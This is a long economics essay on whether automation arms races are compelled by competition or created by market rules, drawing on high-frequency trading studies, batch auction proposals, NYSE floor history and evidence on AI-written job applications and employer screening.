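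Economists have developed this view most fully for stock trading. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) blames the race for speed on how exchanges process orders, not on "evil HFTs" (high-frequency traders).

### How an outdated price becomes a prize

Most exchanges handle messages one at a time as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013) that this rule makes an arms race inevitable. Their opening example is a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, which Spread Networks finished in 2010 at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. One observer said that anyone trading in both cities had to use it "or they're dead." Within a few years, microwave links had cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

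Their model leaves out the usual reasons trading costs money. Every firm sees the same news at the same moment, and anyone can sell a share for exactly what it is worth. Competition should then eliminate the spread, the gap between the prices at which a firm will buy and sell.

An example with invented numbers shows why it doesn't. A share is worth £10.00, and ten equally fast firms trade it. One of them offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. Ninety times an hour, an ordinary investor accepts one of these offers, and the firm earns a penny a share, or £10. Ten times an hour, news moves the share's value by 10 pence. When it rises to £10.10, the firm sends a message to withdraw its offer at £10.01, while the other nine send messages to buy at that price. The exchange must process one of the ten messages first, so the firm has one chance in ten of withdrawing in time.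 Otherwise, a rival gains 9 pence a share, or £90, at the firm's expense.

With ten such races an hour, the prizes total £900. The firm that posts the prices takes £900 from investors and loses £810 in the nine races it doesn't win, which leaves £90. Each of the others wins one race an hour on average and also makes £90. If the spread were wider, firms would undercut each other to post prices, because posting would earn more than racing, and if it were narrower, no firm would want to post them.

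Speed also costs money, and firms keep joining the race until joining is no longer profitable. If fast equipment costs each firm £90 an hour, entry stops at ten firms. Together they spend the whole prize of £900 an hour on speed, and investors pay for all of it through the spread.

In general, let *h* be what a firm earns on one trade with an investor (£10 here), and *J* the change in the value of the shares on offer when news arrives (£100). With *a* investor trades and *b* pieces of news an hour, and *N* firms that each spend *e* an hour on speed, the market settles where

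*ah* = *b*(*J* − *h*) = *Ne*.

The spread depends on how often investors trade and how much the news moves prices, not on the cost of equipment. If equipment cost half as much, twenty firms would race instead of ten, and investors would still pay £900 an hour. All the firms would be better off if none of them invested in speed, but any one of them could then gain by investing.

Budish and colleagues found a similar pattern in price gaps between two investments that both track the S&P 500 share index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from exploiting one barely changed. Firms had to trade faster to earn about the same profit. Budish estimates that such profits total about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide.

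A person can't make a living in this market by posting prices. Someone who matched the £9.99 and £10.01 offers by hand would save the £90 an hour on equipment but lose all ten races. The £900 from investors would go to the faster firms, leaving nothing for wages. Asking for a wider spread wouldn't help, because investors would trade with the machine that offers a better price.

### How a batch auction removes the prize

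Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as one second, and execute them together at a single price.

Most news would then arrive early enough in the interval for everyone to react, and the firm with the outdated price could withdraw it. A firm one millisecond faster than the rest would gain an advantage only from news in the last millisecond or so before the auction, which is a thousandth of a one-second interval. In the example, the faster firm would have this advantage about once in 100 hours of trading, instead of ten times an hour.

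Even then, a fast firm has to outbid the other fast firms. Suppose a slower trader's offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 is still in place when two fast firms learn that the shares are worth £10.10. The firms bid the price up to £10.10, so the slower trader sells the shares for what they are worth. Under continuous trading, the first firm to arrive would have bought them at £10.01.

This protection depends on competition within each auction. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020) shows that if auctions are very frequent, a fast trader is more likely to arrive alone with the news and keep the gain. Longer intervals make that less likely, but they leave prices out of date for longer. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* therefore describes the total cost as U-shaped, high for very short and very long intervals. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026)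 adds that traders have to wait and can't be sure their orders will go through. These are reasons to choose the interval carefully, but in the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, fast traders still gain less from batch auctions than from continuous trading.

Exchanges could also reduce what firms gain from being fastest in other ways. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) explains that an asymmetric speed bump briefly delays orders that might trade at an outdated price, but not the message withdrawing that price. An exchange could instead sell a head start to the highest bidder. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies Arbitrum, a blockchain that does this. Firms then use money for bids that they would otherwise have spent on equipment. This wastes less, but whoever posted the outdated price presumably still loses money.

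None of this would bring people back to posting prices. Budish and colleagues expect algorithmic firms to remain critical to the market, and they think ordinary investors might not even notice one-second auctions. A person who takes three seconds to read a headline and respond would miss every auction held in that time. Auctions would have to be 50 minutes apart for that delay to matter as rarely as a machine's one-millisecond delay does in a one-second auction. Some economists once proposed holding auctions only a few times a day, but Budish and colleagues worry about side effects, for instance on derivatives markets. The argument that rules create the race is stronger than the argument that rules push people out, because better rules could end the spending on speed and still leave all the quoting to machines.

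### Why exchanges may keep the old rules

In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Robin Lee and Shim examine whether an exchange could win business by offering batch auctions, if these are better for investors. US exchanges earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade because they compete so hard on trading fees. They make more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and other speed technology, which batch auctions would make nearly worthless.

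In the model, the first exchange to switch attracts traders and makes a profit. Others then copy it, competition drives trading fees down to cost, and nobody can sell speed any more. Exchanges that foresee this may all keep continuous trading, so the race can persist even though the remedy would work. Investors also have little reason to campaign for a change, because each race costs them about half the smallest price step, while a few trading firms stand to lose a lot. Budish concludes that regulators may have to push for the change, though persuading one exchange to switch might be enough.

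### Why people send too many applications

In hiring, applicants gain more from sending many applications than from sending them quickly. The economist Alvin Roth argues in *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* that a marketplace has to attract many participants and then overcome the congestion they bring, such as more applications than employers can usefully read.

Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, give a simple condition for how many people apply. Let *A* be the number of applications for a job, *V*(*A*) the value of the resulting hire, *c* the cost of applying and *θ* the worker's share of the value. If all applicants have the same chance of being hired, each can expect to gain *θV*(*A*)/*A*. People therefore keep applying as long as

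*θV*(*A*)/*A* ≥ *c*.

More applicants lead to a better hire, but each additional applicant helps less than the last. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of nine applicants has a quality of 0.9 on average, and the best of 99 has a quality of 0.99 on average.

Suppose that *V*(*A*) = 200*A*/(*A* + 5), that the worker and the employer share the value equally (*θ* = 0.5), and that reading an application costs the employer 0.2. People then apply until 100/(*A* + 5) falls to *c*. The efficient number of applications is lower. At that number, another application adds only as much to the value of the hire as it costs to write and read, so 1,000/(*A* + 5)² = *c* + 0.2.

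| | Applying costs 1 | Applying costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications sent | 95 | 995 |
| Efficient number of applications | 24 | 53 |
| Applicants' total spending | 95 | 99.5 |
| Employer's net gain from reading all of them | 76 | −99.5 |
| Employer's net gain from reading a random 45 | 81 | 81 |

When applications are easier to send, the efficient number rises, so some of the increase is useful. But the number people send rises much faster. When 95 people apply, the last applicant expects to gain 1 but adds only 0.1 to the value of the hire. Nearly all of the gain comes from lowering the other applicants' chances, which the last applicant has no reason to consider. Horton and Vasserman note that applicants also ignore the employer's gain from a good match, which can lead to too few applications. In the example, this effect outweighs the harm to other applicants only when fewer than about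 five people apply.

Applicants as a group save nothing when applying becomes cheaper. They spend 95 in total when an application costs 1 and 99.5 when it costs 0.1. In both cases they spend their entire share of the hire's value, just as trading firms spend the whole prize on speed.

A larger number of applications doesn't by itself force the employer to automate. Reading all 995 by hand would cost the employer 199, and the hire would be worth only 99.5. But if the applicants are alike, the employer can read 45 at random and ignore the rest. The hire is then worth 90 and reading costs 9, so the employer nets 81. With 95 applications, the employer would do the same and gain the same amount.

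A limit on applications could still help applicants a lot. If only 53 people applied, they would together keep about 86 of the value instead of nothing. The employer would gain about 81 either way, so it has little reason to impose a limit, much as exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions. The limit would probably have to come from the job board. Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, report that a soft limit on one online labor market reduced applications without measurably harming hiring.

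### When volume does put pressure on the employer

The employer's position changes if many of the applicants are unsuitable. Suppose nine in ten of the 995 are unqualified and apply because it is so easy. The employer now has to read ten applications to find one worth considering. If it reads them by hand, its best option is to read about 108, which yields about 11 qualified people and nets about 47.

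Software that removed the unqualified applicants perfectly would bring the employer back to 81, so the employer would pay up to 34 for it. A fee, a short test or recruiting through referrals would be worth just as much if it kept those applicants away. Reading by hand is also still worthwhile. In this example, it stops being worthwhile only when fewer than one applicant in a hundred is qualified, because the first application read is then worth less than the 0.2 it costs to read. The employer then has to change something, but it doesn't have to automate.

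Some applicants may also have taken other jobs by the time an employer reads their applications. If half of them have, the employer in the example does best by reading about 61 applications, which nets about 74. Software that ranks résumés does not reduce this problem. In *Managing congestion in matching markets*, Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria model a whole market that has it. When applying is easy and jobs are plentiful, employers waste so much effort on people who are no longer available that some employers leave the market. When jobs are scarce and screening is easy, applicants face a "tragedy of the commons" and send many applications that nobody reads.

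Arnosti and colleagues find that limiting applications can greatly help one side with little harm to the other, and sometimes helps both. Charging applicants a fee helps employers as much as a limit does, but it leaves applicants worse off unless the platform gives the money back or uses a longer application form that makes screening easier.

American employers' response to online job search also suggests that a higher volume of applications need not remove people from hiring. Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, find that as applications per job seeker rose, human resource staff who screen candidates grew as a share of employment. Employers also became choosier and took longer to fill jobs. These changes were larger in industries where more job hunting took place online. That comparison can't rule out other causes, and most of the period came before language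 models could read applications cheaply. Still, easier applications seem at first to have created more work for the people who screen them. Bagga and Mann estimate that AI has accelerated the longer trend, although less informative applications have offset about half of the fall in application costs.

### Cheap applications as weak signals

Weinberg and Zou (2016), in *Signal to noise in matching markets*, model college admissions as if reading applications took no time or money. Each student fits in especially well at their favorite college. The student knows this, but the college can't verify it, because any student can claim to fit in well. The college's only evidence of the fit is that the student applied.

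If each student applies to only one college, all of a college's applicants are especially good fits, but if each applies to ten, only about one applicant in ten is, and the college has to guess which. More applications give a college more strong students to choose from but make it harder to tell who fits best. Beyond some point, both students and colleges can end up with worse matches. The model already assumes that reading applications takes no time or money, so automating the reading doesn't solve the problem.

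*Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (Dani, Harris and colleagues, 2026) studies a hiring market in which applicants can also crowd each other out. There are as many firms as applicants, and each firm makes one offer. In the simplest version, applications all look the same, so each firm picks one at random. If each applicant applies to one firm, about 63% get an offer. With three applications each, 68% do. With ten each, the paper's formula gives 65%, and the share falls back toward 63% as the number keeps rising. The share is lower with one application each because some firms get no applications, and it falls when everyone applies widely because many firms make offers to the same people.

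A small amount of credible information does better than more applications. If a trusted service marks each application as the sender's first choice, second choice and so on, and firms favor the highest-ranked ones, up to about 75% of applicants get an offer. The mark is informative because each applicant can give only one firm first place. The same claim in a cover letter doesn't work, because an applicant can make it to every firm.

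Tailored cover letters were once credible too. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterward.

Employers may still keep asking for such material. Qian and Yu point out that an employer who cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to drop a requirement that burdens applicants rather than itself. In one of their examples, the employer hires the same people it would have chosen from credentials alone, while applicants spend nearly the full value of the job on producing reports. Any employer could change this rule without waiting for anyone else.

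### Questions that divide the three views

All three views predict that automation will spread, so its spread doesn't favor any one of them. Their predictions differ on five other questions.

| | Each step compels the next | Automation is a gain | Rules create the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response forced? | Yes, parties that rely on people fall behind | Often, but they benefit from it | Only where the rules reward speed or volume and other responses are worse |
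| Do the two sides' machines cancel out? | Largely, and neither side can stop | No, costs fall or results improve | Yes, for as long as the prize remains |
| Do people return without a rule? | No | Where customers will pay for them or machine errors are expensive | Seldom, since those who set the rules may profit from the race |
| Do the people who remain control anything? | Less and less | Yes, through audits, monitoring and shutdowns | If the rules leave them time and authority to act |
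| Can rules slow automation? | Briefly, until parties evade them or move away | Yes, though they may also block gains | Yes, even if the technology stays the same |

To find out whether parties were forced to automate, one has to look at those that didn't. If employers who charged a fee, limited applications or read only a sample of them did as well as those who bought software, automation was one option among several. If they lost good candidates or went out of business, the case that automation was forced is stronger.

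A change of rules is a better test of what causes the race than improved results on one side. If spending on speed or volume falls when a rule changes and the technology doesn't, the old rule was at least part of the cause. If spending soon recovers because firms have found a way around the new rule, competition was the stronger force. Improved results on one side don't show whether the two sides' automation cancels out. A hospital that wins more appeals after buying software may only be recovering what it lost when the insurer bought its own. Even clear evidence that the effects cancel out wouldn't decide between the first view and the third, because both predict it.

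If a company rehires people because customers complained, that is evidence against the claim that companies are forced to automate, as long as no law required the rehiring and the new staff can make decisions. Judging whether people have control requires knowing how often they change a machine's decision and whether they can do so before the decision causes harm.

The answers may well differ between markets. A stock exchange has one rulebook, which a regulator can order it to change. Nobody sets the rules for all employers, so if one job board limits applications, people may move to another.

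## Stock trading: were people forced out, and who gained?

Dealers and brokers once handled most share trades. Dealers used their own money to buy and sell at prices they posted, while brokers carried out clients' orders. Machines now do most of both jobs, but for different reasons. Faster traders could profit at a dealer's expense whenever a posted price went out of date, so dealers had to respond. Brokers lost work mainly because software could do it more cheaply.

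### From the trading floor to machines

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traditionally relied on specialists, dealers who each handled particular shares and executed every trade by hand. The exchange began taking electronic orders in 1976, at first only for 100 shares. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) uses its own data and earlier studies to show how the floor's share of trading then fell.

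| Period | Floor's share of NYSE volume |
|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 70% |
| 1997 | 55% |
| 1999 | About 50% |
| June 2006 | Just over 20% |
| Mid-2007 | Under 10% |

Electronic trading was available long before most traders used it. The Instinet network opened in 1969. *Financial Regulation and Automation Adoption* (Tremacoldi-Rossi, 2021) explains that floor brokers resisted automation because they feared losing their fees and their skills becoming obsolete. They could resist because traders owned most exchanges. In 1997 the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, was still spending $300 million on a new trading floor. The next year its members voted out their chairman for trying to offer the exchange's contracts on an electronic platform. A competitor that had invested in electronic trading bought the exchange in 2007, and the floor closed in 2015.

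A change in US rules made it harder for exchanges to avoid automating. Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2005 and which took full effect in October 2007, requires brokers to send an order to whichever exchange has the best price, but only if a computer can trade against that price immediately. Brokers could ignore the best offer if a specialist had to approve the trade. The NYSE gave this as one of its reasons for introducing its Hybrid market between October 2006 and January 2007. The Hybrid market raised the limit on automatic trades from 1,099 shares to one million.

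High-frequency trading grew from about 20% of US share volume in 2005 to more than 60% in 2009, according to figures that Tremacoldi-Rossi cites. *Implications of high-frequency trading for security markets* (Linton and Mahmoodzadeh, 2018) gives an estimate as high as 75% for 2009. Exchanges also became faster. The delay in the London Stock Exchange's system fell from 0.6 seconds before 2000 to 113 microseconds by February 2011.

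This history partly supports the view that market rules create the race. Traders had been able to trade electronically for decades, and high-frequency trading took off after a rule rewarded speed. But the floor had already lost more than half its share by June 2006, before the Hybrid market opened and more than a year before the rule took full effect. The decline became noticeable in 2002, when the NYSE began showing its list of waiting orders to traders off the floor. The rule seems to have sped up a change already happening.

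### Why human dealers couldn't keep up

A dealer who posts a price gives everyone else the option to trade at that price. The option is worth more the longer the dealer takes to change the price, because the share's value has more time to move. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh use a standard formula for pricing options to estimate what the dealer gives away. For each share on offer, it is roughly

*Sσ*√*τ* / √(2π),

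where *S* is the share price, *σ* measures how much the price varies over a year and *τ* is how long the offer stands, in years.

Suppose a dealer offers 10,000 shares at £10 each, and *σ* is 30%. A person who takes three seconds to notice news and change the price gives away about £7.50. A machine that takes three milliseconds gives away about 24 pence. The machine is a thousand times faster but gives away only about 32 times less, because the amount is proportional to the square root of the time. Still, the human dealer bears the larger cost many times a day and has to recover it from investors.

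A human dealer can recover losses on outdated prices by widening the spread between buying and selling prices. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh point out that currency counters at airports do this. They typically set their prices for a whole day, and the spread might reach 30% on the day before an election. Travelers pay it because they are in a hurry. Investors in shares can get a better price from a faster dealer, so a human dealer with a wider spread would trade mostly when news had made the posted price outdated. The human dealer would then have to automate or stop posting prices.

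Brokers faced a different kind of competition, from programs that could do similar work for less money. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2007) describes a pension fund that wants to buy 30,000 shares of IBM. The fund might once have hired a floor broker to buy a few shares at a time through the day, to avoid pushing up the price. A program can split the order in much the same way. The fund would have wanted the saving even if nobody else had automated, so this isn't reactive automation.

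However, investors bought some of their technology because the pressure to automate had spread to them from dealers. In a 2012 survey that Linton and Mahmoodzadeh summarize, investment firms complained that they needed order-splitting software and computers close to the exchange to keep up with faster traders.

### What happened to firms and their workers

Tremacoldi-Rossi provides unusually detailed evidence on who gained and who left. US stock traders need a license, so a public register records where they have worked and what they may trade. He used the register to follow more than 500,000 financial workers and combined it with over 80,000 annual financial reports from broker-dealers, firms that trade shares for themselves or for customers.

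He then compared counties where investment firms had many computers per worker in 2004 with counties where they had fewer. Firms with more computers per worker could adopt automated trading more easily, so Regulation NMS should have affected them more. The table shows his estimates of how outcomes changed after the rule for each additional computer per worker. One additional computer per worker is a large difference, because the average was only about one.

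| Outcome | Change per additional computer per worker |
|---|---|
| Combined annual profit of a county's broker-dealers | About $1 million higher |
| Average broker-dealer's annual profit | $98,000 higher |
| Share of profits earned by the larger half of firms | 4 percentage points higher |
| Chance that someone trading stocks in 2007 still did so | 2 percentage points lower |
| Number of brokerage clerks | Almost 50% lower |
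| Pay of college-educated workers relative to less skilled ones | 9 percentage points higher |

Profits at firms that were already in business rose by only a little over half as much as the average, so part of the increase in the average came from more profitable firms replacing weaker ones. The largest firms became more likely to survive, as did firms with fewer than 50 stock traders, many of which specialized in trading their own money. Medium-sized firms did not become more likely to survive, and fewer new firms entered the business.

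The effect on stock traders looks much larger in a second comparison. After 2007, they were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to remain in their occupation than investment advisers or municipal bond traders in the same counties, whose work was much less automated. In the first comparison, clerks who wrote out orders and kept records suffered more than traders. Firms may have hired slightly more programmers and analysts, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

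These results are harder to interpret because Regulation NMS took full effect just before the financial crisis. Tremacoldi-Rossi got similar results when he left out the five largest investment banks or New York. He also found no comparable job losses among bankers, insurance agents and other financial workers in the more computerized counties. The crisis is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though he acknowledges that it could explain some of it.

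The study shows that people left stock trading, but not that they ended up worse off. It counts a trader who obtained a license for a different financial job as having left for good, even if the new job paid more. Total stock-trading employment rose by 40,000 between 2000 and 2007 and then fell by 60,000, but those totals don't show how many people who left found comparable work. So the claim that people move to other work remains largely untested for stock traders.

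### What the people on the floor contributed

Hendershott and Moulton used the switch to the Hybrid market to measure what floor traders had been doing for investors. They compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar stocks on Nasdaq, an electronic exchange. As the floor's share of trading in the NYSE group fell from 15% to 11%, orders went through faster, but trading costs and short-lived price swings increased relative to Nasdaq.

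A likely reason is that floor traders dealt with one another every day. If a broker used private information to take advantage of a specialist, the specialist could offer that broker worse terms next time. This encouraged cooperation in a way that anonymous electronic trading doesn't. But the floor put outsiders at a disadvantage, since the people on it could see and respond to orders before anyone else.

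During the pandemic, the NYSE closed its floor on March 23, 2020, kept electronic trading open and reopened the floor on May 26. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared the affected shares with others and found that the closure increased both spreads and pricing errors. Pricing errors rose by between 2% and 6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023). The researchers' explanation is that people on the floor exchange information that electronic systems don't carry, and that clients can give a broker some freedom to decide how to trade.

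The closure had the opposite effect on the auction that sets each share's final price of the day. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) explains that most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or change orders until ten seconds before the 4:00 p.m. close. The exchange's public forecasts of the closing price left out the brokers' orders until 3:55, so other investors had to place their orders without knowing how much the brokers wanted to buy or sell.

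While the floor was closed, the gap between the forecast at 3:55 and the final price shrank by nearly a third. The exchange had also matched 84% of the auction's eventual volume by 3:55, up from 56%. Nasdaq's auctions didn't change significantly over the same period, and the improvement at the NYSE disappeared when the floor reopened.

These findings are compatible because floor traders can help investors during the day and still make the closing auction worse if the rules let them act after everyone else. Before the pandemic, floor brokers still entered 35% of the auction's orders by hand, a substantial role they had kept partly because of their special access. Hu and Murphy estimate that the fees on these late orders brought the NYSE an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018, which gave the exchange a reason to preserve the arrangement.

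According to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, the exchange lost no significant market share when its floor closed. That suggests most customers could do without floor traders for two months, though it is weak evidence of what they would choose over several years.

### Measuring the race in London

The cost of the race among machines was hard to measure because ordinary market data record only the trades and price changes that succeed. If ten firms try to buy at an outdated price and one succeeds, the data show only that purchase. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or withdraw an offer. The messages covered the 350 largest UK-listed companies.

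They found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays in its computers.

Races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The share was 44% under Aquilina and colleagues' broadest definition, which counts attempts up to three milliseconds apart. The average race was worth about £2 to the winner, and even among the more valuable races, few were worth more than £7. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later.

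Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling at outdated prices, but had posted only 42% of the prices that racers traded against. Slower firms had posted the other 58%, so they were the source of much of the profit. Those firms were still posting prices, which means a firm could stay in the market without being among the fastest, though it did need machines.

Aquilina and colleagues worked out what races cost investors by comparing the winners' profits with the volume of trading outside races. The profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of that volume. Investors paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points. On a £10,000 trade, that is slightly more than £3, of which about 53 pence was due to races. Removing the races would therefore reduce this cost by about 17%.

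Extrapolating these results to share trading worldwide gives the figure of about $5 billion a year mentioned earlier. That figure is rough because it is based on nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and other markets have different rules. The measurements are also eleven years old, so they are better evidence that the race was real and costly than of its exact cost today.

### Whether investors gained overall

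Racing adds to investors' costs, but automation as a whole seems to have lowered them. In 2003 the NYSE began automatically updating the best available prices, which specialists had been updating by hand. It made the change for different shares at different times, which let Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld test the effect on costs by comparing shares that had switched with those that hadn't.

Faster updates made trading programs more useful, so traders used them more. Spreads narrowed for large companies' shares, mainly because firms posting prices lost less to better-informed traders. There was no clear effect for smaller companies, though the test was also weaker for them. Firms that posted prices also earned more, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The researchers suggest that few firms had good programs at first, so competition was too weak to pass the whole saving on to investors.

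This result is consistent with the rise in costs after the Hybrid market opened. The 2003 change gave everyone quicker information and left the floor in place, whereas the Hybrid market moved trading away from people who had been helping one another find buyers and sellers. Machines could have lowered costs in 2003 and still been an imperfect substitute for those people in the Hybrid market.

Trading became cheaper partly because of automation and partly because US exchanges, which used to price shares in eighths of a dollar, later switched to cents. For a $50 share, the switch reduced the smallest possible spread from 0.25% of the price to 0.02%. Hendershott and colleagues excluded this effect by studying only the period after the switch, but simple comparisons between the 1990s and today include it.

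Most of the fall in trading costs came in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite. Firms have since cut their reaction times from thousandths of a second to millionths, but investors have not saved a comparable amount. The gains from replacing paper and telephones therefore don't justify spending more to save another microsecond.

Speed can help both sides when they aren't racing for an outdated price. If a dealer sells all the shares on offer and takes a minute to post a new offer, buyers gain little from checking more than once a minute. If the dealer posts again within a second, buyers have reason to check more often, and their quicker purchases give the dealer more reason to be fast. The two sides' investments in speed are then strategic complements, and both can benefit from more trading. But this benefit must eventually run out, since an investor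 who plans to hold a share for a year gains almost nothing from buying it ten microseconds sooner.

There is similar evidence from currency markets of a gain that was unevenly shared. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) found that computer trading made opportunities for triangular arbitrage rarer. In triangular arbitrage, a trader profits from inconsistent exchange rates. If $100 buys ¥15,000, ¥15,000 buys €93.75 and each euro buys $1.10, a trader who makes all three exchanges ends up with about $103, though real gaps are far smaller.

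Computers made exchange rates more consistent mainly by trading at prices that others had posted. Consistent rates are useful to everyone, but a trader who was slow to update one of the three rates would have lost the money the computer made. Chaboud and colleagues also found that computers tended to follow similar strategies, although on average this didn't make the market work worse.

Investment firms have questioned whether narrow spreads actually lower their trading costs. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh summarize a survey in which these firms complained that attractive prices often vanished before slower traders could reach them, and that fast firms detected large orders and traded ahead of them. These complaints matter most to pension funds and others that trade in bulk. A private investor buying a few shares is more likely to get the advertised price.

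### AI in trading in 2026

Most of the programs that replaced dealers weren't AI agents that can plan and carry out a long series of tasks. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that financial firms now have such agents, but that trading firms mostly use them for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly. In an earlier letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden wrote that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but that more of them intended to adopt it.

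Many agents could respond to the same news in the same way and make price swings worse. The Bank of England is working with other central banks on simulations to find out when this might happen. Chaboud and colleagues found that similar strategies did no harm on average, but this offers limited reassurance because central banks worry most about unusual periods of stress.

AI could also change the work of the people who design trading strategies. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, expects generative AI to speed up coding a strategy, testing it on past data and putting it into use. Programmers and analysts fared better than clerks in the last wave of automation, but they may be more exposed to this one. Trading firms may need fewer of them for each strategy, though firms could respond by trying many more strategies.

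Adrian also thinks automated trading could spread from shares and major currencies to less frequently traded assets. Dealers in these markets have had some protection because there are fewer prices to compare and buyers often have to call for a quote. Municipal bond traders, whom Tremacoldi-Rossi used as a comparison group because they still did much of their business by voice, could then face the same choice as stock dealers did.

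## Hiring: must employers answer automated applications with automated screening?

Employers are under pressure because they receive so many applications and can now learn so little about the applicant from each one. A slow employer may lose a good candidate to another job, but unlike a slow dealer, it doesn't risk someone trading at its expense in the seconds before it responds.

### How far applications have risen

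LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, reports a 30% rise in applications since before the pandemic, the lowest of several estimates. *The AI Hiring Doom Loop* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a 239% increase, to about 3.4 times the earlier number, from Greenhouse, whose platform handles 22 million applications a month. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022.

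| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Increase | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2026 | Applications that job seekers send | 30% since before the pandemic | Recruiting tools, including an AI hiring assistant |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | Job applications | 45% in one year | The same |
| Simplify | Applications per job seeker per month | From 22 in 2024 to 45 in May 2025 | Job-search services |
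| Greenhouse | Applications | 239% | Hiring software |
| Stanford HAI | Applications for entry-level jobs | Nearly 200% since 2022 | Nothing (it is a university institute) |

LinkedIn reports that applications rose by 45% in one year but by only 30% since before the pandemic. These figures are hard to reconcile unless applications fell in between, or one figure is a total and the other an average per person.

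The same difference could explain much of the gap between LinkedIn's and Greenhouse's figures. Suppose each job seeker sends 30% more applications, there are 20% more job seekers, and employers advertise a third fewer jobs. Total applications then rise by 56%, while applications per job rise by 134%. Comparisons with 2022 also make the increase look larger, because US employers had unusually many openings that year and applicants had less need to apply widely.

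None of these figures is due to AI alone. Burleigh reports that US job openings fell to 7.08 million in August 2026 and that monthly hiring was close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. People who can't find work apply for more jobs, whether or not they use a chatbot.

An employer's screening workload depends on the number of applications per job. If a recruiter used to spend just over eight hours reading 100 applications for each job, a 30% rise brings that to under 11 hours, which few firms would need software to handle. A 239% rise brings it to 28 hours. LinkedIn and Greenhouse both sell tools for handling large numbers of applicants, so both benefit when employers worry about application volume, and Greenhouse's figure gives employers more reason to buy.

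Greenhouse also calculates that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation, according to *Human Resources Director*. This isn't necessarily a result of automation, because people reject most applicants too. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a firm where human recruiters turned down 95% of applicants after a first look at their résumés.

### What employers did when cover letters lost their value

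The best evidence of how employers respond when applicants' writing stops being informative comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. Anaïs Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. In April 2023 the site gave some members a button that writes a tailored proposal from the job description.

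Galdin and Silbert measured what tailoring was worth before chatbots by having a language model rate how closely each proposal fitted the job. In coding jobs, a clearly better-tailored proposal (one standard deviation above average) helped a worker as much as lowering their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who wrote tailored proposals had spent more time on them, and workers who spent more time were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

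To estimate how much damage this could do, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before language models, then removed all written signals from it. Employers in the simulation see only prices and facts such as a worker's reputation on the site.

| Outcome in the simulation | Change when written signals disappear |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | 19% lower |
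| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% higher |
| Average wages | 5% lower |
| Share of jobs filled | 1.5% lower |
| Workers' total gain | 4% lower |
| Employers' total gain | Up to 1% higher |

Able workers lose out partly because they tend to charge more. Without a letter to justify the higher price, they compete with cheaper workers who look much the same. A worker's record doesn't help much, because reputation and other visible facts account for only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimate.

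The last row of the table shows that employers in this simulation get worse workers but pay less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. They would therefore have little reason to buy software to replace the lost signal, even though able workers would want them to. This result depends on workers competing hard on price, as they do on Freelancer. An employer that offers a fixed salary would get the worse workers without paying less.

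*Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, covers 5.8 million bids on more than 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the button's launch to five months after. Nearly two-thirds of the workers who had the button tried it. Workers used it to generate about 17% of all letters, and submitted more than three-quarters of those within a minute.

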